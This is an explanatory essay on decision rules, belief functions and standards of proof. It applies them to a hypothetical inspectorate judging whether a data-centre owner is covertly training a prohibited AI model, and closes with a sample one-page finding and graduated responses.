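
*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) reviews the main rules for such cases. A cautious inspectorate would compare the worst cases and inspect, since 12 is the lowest of the maximum costs. An optimistic one would compare the best cases and close the matter. The Hurwicz rule gives the worst case a weight of α and the best case a weight of 1 − α. Under this rule, the inspectorate would close the matter if α is below 0.10, ask for clarification if it is between 0.10 and 0.24, and inspect if it is higher. For these three actions, choosing α is equivalent to choosing a probability of 0.34α, so the inspectorate has to justify α as carefully as it would a probability.

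Minimising the largest regret also favours inspection. But Denœux shows that adding a new option can reverse the order in which this rule ranks two existing ones, which a party to a dispute could exploit.

Other rules leave some options unranked. One eliminates an action only if some alternative has a lower expected cost at every probability in the range. This eliminates accusation, because its lowest expected cost, 198, is far above the highest expected cost of any alternative. The other three actions remain, because each has the lowest expected cost at some probability in the range. The inspectorate can then defer its judgement, but closing the matter would not be a neutral way to do so, because it would end the search for evidence.

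With a 1% prior, an accusation is therefore unsupported whatever the detection rates are. With a 10% prior, the range would be 0 to 85%, still below the 92% threshold. If the prior were above about 19%, the top of the range would exceed the threshold, and the inspectorate could no longer rule out an accusation on these grounds.

The case for inspection is strong but not conclusive. At the top of the range, inspecting has a lower expected loss than closing the matter if it would find more than about 15% of violations. The 80% detection rate assumed above is also unmeasured, but the argument doesn't depend on its accuracy. Near the bottom of the range, an inspection would waste up to 5 units, which is small compared with the harm it might prevent.

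Smets's pignistic method avoids the choice of α by splitting uncommitted mass equally among the hypotheses, but the answer can then depend on irrelevant distinctions. Denœux gives an example with three economic scenarios and several stocks, in which equal probabilities favour one stock. Dividing one scenario into two, with and without life on Mars, makes a different stock the best choice, although the payoffs are the same. Denœux also cites a proof by Nic Wilson that, across all subdivisions, the pignistic expected value ranges over the whole interval between the worst and best cases. The choice of hypotheses can therefore affect the result as much as the choice of α.

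An inspectorate that has left out the prior should not use belief and plausibility as the limits on p, the probability of violation. When the analyst halves the reliability of the two silent layers under violation, belief in violation is 0.94 and plausibility is 0.97. The expected loss from accusing would seem to be between 10 and 17, compared with about 24 for inspecting, so the inspectorate would accuse. With the 1% prior included, the same evidence gives a 15% probability of violation, and the expected loss from accusing is about 255.

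### The betting argument

Bayesians often defend the rules of probability by arguing that anyone whose degrees of belief break them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In the running case, when every layer has a reliability of 0.5, the analyst has a belief of 0.29 in violation and 0.41 in compliance. Suppose the analyst treats these beliefs as fair prices and sells a ticket on each hypothesis that pays 1 if the hypothesis is true. The sales bring in 0.70, but one ticket must pay out 1, so the analyst is certain to lose 0.30.

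The analyst can avoid a certain loss by treating belief as the highest price they would pay for a ticket and plausibility as the lowest price they would accept for one, much as Walley interprets lower and upper probabilities. A buyer would then pay 0.59 + 0.71 = 1.30 for the two tickets.

Smets's version of the theory, the transferable belief model (TBM), instead separates belief from betting by converting beliefs to pignistic probabilities only for decisions. Here those probabilities are 0.44 for violation and 0.56 for compliance. Smets (2005) argues that anyone who accepts expected utility must convert beliefs this way.

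The separation prevents a guaranteed loss from bets made at one time, but not necessarily from bets made before and after new evidence. In the earlier example, a mafia boss tosses a coin to choose either Mary or one of two men, Peter and Paul, as the assassin. The police will announce whether Peter is the assassin. Before they do, the pignistic probabilities are 1/2 for Mary and 1/4 for each man, so 2/3 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if Mary is guilty and is refunded if Peter is. If the police clear Peter, Mary's probability under Dempster's rule is 1/2. The bettor would then accept 1/2 for the ticket and lose 1/6. A side bet that costs 1/8 and pays 1/6 if Peter is innocent is also fair at the original odds. A bettor who makes both bets loses 1/8 whoever is guilty.

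Smets (1993), in *No Dutch Book can be built against the TBM*, denied that such a loss is possible, even though the model does not update by Bayes' rule. The example produces a guaranteed loss for someone who accepts every bet at the current pignistic odds, so Smets can be right only if the bettor refuses some of those bets.

An inspectorate does not take bets on violations, so nobody can exploit it in quite the way the Dutch book argument describes. The closest it could come is paying for a measure and later reversing it for a reason it could have foreseen. The argument is a good reason not to use Dempster–Shafer beliefs as prices or probabilities, but it gives only weak support for rejecting them as summaries of evidence.

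### Pearl's objection and Shafer's reply

Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, makes a more practical objection. Suppose the evidence would justify a belief of 0.9 in compliance if a data centre used new chips, and 0.7 if it used old ones. An inspectorate that doesn't know which chips are installed should still have a belief of at least 0.7. But belief-function systems commonly represent each conditional statement as a separate rule that holds with the stated probability. Compliance then follows for certain only if both rules hold, which gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

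Finer distinctions make this worse. If the inspectorate considered ten possible types of chip and had a belief of 0.9 for each, its overall belief would be 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. An ordinary probability would be 0.9 however many types there were. Pearl acknowledges that conditional statements can be represented in other ways but expects similar difficulties.

Another of Pearl's examples does not depend on how the analyst represents such statements. In a monitoring version, prohibited work is taking place in one of two halls, nobody knows which, and inspectors will toss a coin to decide which hall to search. They have an even chance of searching the right hall, wherever the work is. Yet their Dempster–Shafer belief that they will succeed is zero, because neither result of the toss guarantees success. If they were told which hall contained the work, but the coin still decided where they searched,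 their belief would rise to 0.5, whichever hall it was.

An inspectorate that used Dempster–Shafer beliefs to plan would undervalue random inspections and might pay for information that did not improve its chances. Pearl traces the problem to the meaning of belief as the probability that the evidence proves a hypothesis. Decisions usually depend instead on the probability that the hypothesis is true.

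According to Pearl, Shafer takes belief to measure the strength of the arguments for a hypothesis, not the chance that it is true. On this reading, zero is the correct answer in the example of the two halls, because the inspectors have no proof that they will succeed. This removes the apparent contradiction, but it also means that belief alone is a poor guide to where to send inspectors.

In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer also argues that Bayesians face one of the same puzzles, the three prisoners and the guard. In Shafer's version, one of the three will be executed, and the guard tells prisoner A the name of another prisoner who will go free. If A simply conditions on that release, the probability of A's execution rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name the guard gives. To avoid this, A needs a probability for each name the guard might give if A is to be executed.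 Shafer says that if A has no evidence about that, A has no good Bayesian argument.

This reply works for the prisoners but not for the two halls, where nobody chooses what to reveal. It is still a useful warning, because the owner of a data centre may be in the guard's position. If an inspectorate lets the owner decide which logs to hand over, it has to model that choice. The inspectorate would do better to choose which records to examine before it knows what they contain.

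*The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions* (1992) accepts Pearl's argument under its stated assumptions but questions whether a number's meaning must always be independent of how it was constructed. Pearl's requirement seems reasonable for an inspectorate's finding, since the accused state had no part in constructing the number. Pearl (1999) later wrote that interpreting belief as a "probability of necessity" had settled these difficulties and clarified where belief functions would be useful. A formal accusation is a plausible example, because the question is whether the evidence proves a violation.

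### What a standard of proof compares

The legal scholar Kevin Clermont argues that courts already reason somewhat like this. On the usual probabilistic view, a civil claim succeeds if it is more than 50% likely to be true. *Trial by Traditional Probability, Relative Plausibility, or Belief Function?* (Clermont, 2015) says the court should instead compare its belief that the claim is true with its belief that it is false, even if both are small, and leave uncommitted belief aside. *Common Sense on Standards of Proof* adds that the factfinder should start with no belief either way and will usually still have much uncommitted belief at the end.

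Several earlier analyses give these results under Clermont's comparison:

| Analysis | Belief in violation | Belief in compliance | Greater belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running case, no discounts | 0.69 | 0.30 | violation |
| Running case, every layer at r = 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.41 | compliance |
| Running case, silent layers at 0.5 under violation | 0.94 | 0.03 | violation |
| Three silences, detection rates unknown | 0.13 | 0 | violation |

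In the last row, the comparison favours violation although no layer has raised an alarm. An inspectorate would therefore also need a minimum level of belief, much as courts require a party to produce some evidence before the other side has to answer it.

The comparison also leaves out how rare violations are. This may matter less in court, where someone has usually investigated a case before bringing it. An inspectorate that monitors every site, most of them compliant, will get many false alarms. Clermont's approach would suit such an inspectorate better after a focused investigation than after a routine alarm.

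Clermont, in *A Theory for Evaluating Evidence Against the Standard of Proof*, objects that probability hides uncertainty caused by poor evidence. That is true of the 2.2% figure but not of the 0 to 34% range. Clermont also proposes that belief in two facts together should equal the weaker of the two beliefs, not their product. If an accusation required proof that some work was both undeclared and prohibited, and belief in each fact was 0.6, the combined belief would be 0.6 under this rule. If the two beliefs were probabilities, 0.6 would be the highest possible joint probability. It would be 0.36 if the facts were independent and could be as low as 0.2. An inspectorate should not make an accusation that depends on the highest of these figures.

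### Tests for a sceptical accused state

An accused state will look for the weakest step in the argument, so the inspectorate should look for it first. It can start by naming a source for every input. Clean sessions can support the false-alarm rates, and staged violations can support limits on the detection rates. The inspectorate can also record who chose the prior and the costs, and when. The assumed detection rate of 0.9 for attestation is a guess with no source, so the inspectorate should replace it with the range it can justify.

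Next, the inspectorate should repeat the decision for every admissible value of d. In the running case, it cannot defend closing the matter, because that is the cheapest action only when p is below 3.3%. The decision not to accuse holds at every value. Inspection is not always the cheapest action, but the inspectorate can defend it by showing that it never costs over 5 units more than the cheapest one.

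The result should also be the same whatever order the reports arrive in. Bayes' rule and Dempster's rule both meet this requirement, but PCR5 does not if the analyst combines the reports one at a time.

Finally, the inspectorate should check how much reassurance comes from untested layers. It can do this by recalculating p with each silent layer's detection rate set equal to its false-alarm rate, so that the layer's silence no longer counts as evidence. In the running case, p rises from 2.2% to 29%, so a finding of compliance fails this test. The finding would pass if trials or engineering analysis supported detection rates high enough to keep p below the threshold for closing the matter.

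Before making an accusation, the inspectorate should run the opposite check, using the detection rates most favourable to the accused state. In the running case, the result at those rates would clear the owner, so the inspectorate would also need evidence that a violator could have evaded the layers that raised no alarm.

### A one-page finding

The inspectorate could present its finding in a standard form. This one covers the imaginary inspection, with the invented costs used above:

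| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the owner training a prohibited model at this data centre? |
| Reports | Current sensor: alarm. Chip attestation and staff interviews: silence. |
| False-alarm rates | Sensor 0.02, attestation 0.01, interviews 0.10. Provisional: to support these as upper limits, the layers need about 150, 300 and 30 silent clean sessions respectively. |
| Detection rates | Unknown. Each may lie anywhere from the layer's false-alarm rate to 1. |
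| Prior | 1%, which the inspectorate chose before the visit. |
| Discounts | None. |
| Dependence | The calculation treats the layers as independent. Nobody has tested this against violators. |
| Combined evidence | Likelihood ratio between 0 and 50. |
| Probability of violation | 0 to 34%. With a 10% prior, 0 to 85%. |
| Illustrative single figure | 2.2%, if the detection rates are 0.8 for the sensor, 0.9 for attestation and 0.5 for the interviews. Not used for the finding. |
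| Costs | Missed violation 100, false accusation 300, inspection 5, clarification 1. |
| Missing hypothesis | Harmless but undeclared work may have set off the sensor. |
| Finding | Undetermined. The evidence does not support an accusation or justify closing the matter. |
| Next step | Ask the owner what drew the extra current, test the sensor, then inspect if the alarm remains unexplained. |
| What would change the finding | A sensor fault, a verified innocent explanation, or evidence about what attestation can detect. |
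| Owner's reply | To be attached before publication. |

The form puts the range before the single figure because readers tend to remember one number. An inspectorate that prefers belief functions could add belief and plausibility, but it would have to explain each discount and state whether the two values include the prior.

### Graduated responses

Baker and colleagues propose increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous findings under an AI agreement, starting with a request for clarification. They note that studies of arms control recommend permanent commissions of experts from the parties, which can deal with misunderstandings before they become accusations.

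If the answer is unsatisfactory, the inspectorate could begin a focused investigation, using its existing methods more intensively by interviewing more staff, examining a larger sample of the chips' work or running new technical tests. The IAEA does something similar when it re-establishes the physical inventory of a nuclear facility, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues point out that the cost also gives parties a reason to avoid causing ambiguity through carelessness. The running case justifies these two steps, since neither requires the inspectorate to believe a violation is likely.

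A further step would be more intrusive verification, such as letting compliance tests release more information or letting people inspect material that normally only automated programs see, which could eventually include the owner's code. The inspectorate would then have to weigh the possible loss of trade or military secrets, which would raise the probability needed to justify an inspection.

In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would allow the inspectorate to demand that some or all of a party's AI computing clusters shut down while it investigates. This would stop a violation on the declared machines but might be very expensive for a compliant owner. The decision should depend on both the probability of violation and how much harm could occur during the investigation. A range of 0 to 34% might justify a short pause if the suspected training run could cause a catastrophe within days, but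 not if the inspectorate could safely wait for the sensor test.

Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, to deter a party from committing a serious violation through a series of ambiguous ones. Such penalties are the hardest step to defend when the layers are untested. Under the assumed detection rates, about 176 of every 180 parties with the running case's pattern of reports would be compliant, and even at the top of the range about two-thirds would be. The inspectorate could address repeated ambiguity without punishing so many innocent parties by keeping the unresolved evidence on file and combining it with later reports, provided that it checks whether a persistent sensor fault is causing the alarms.
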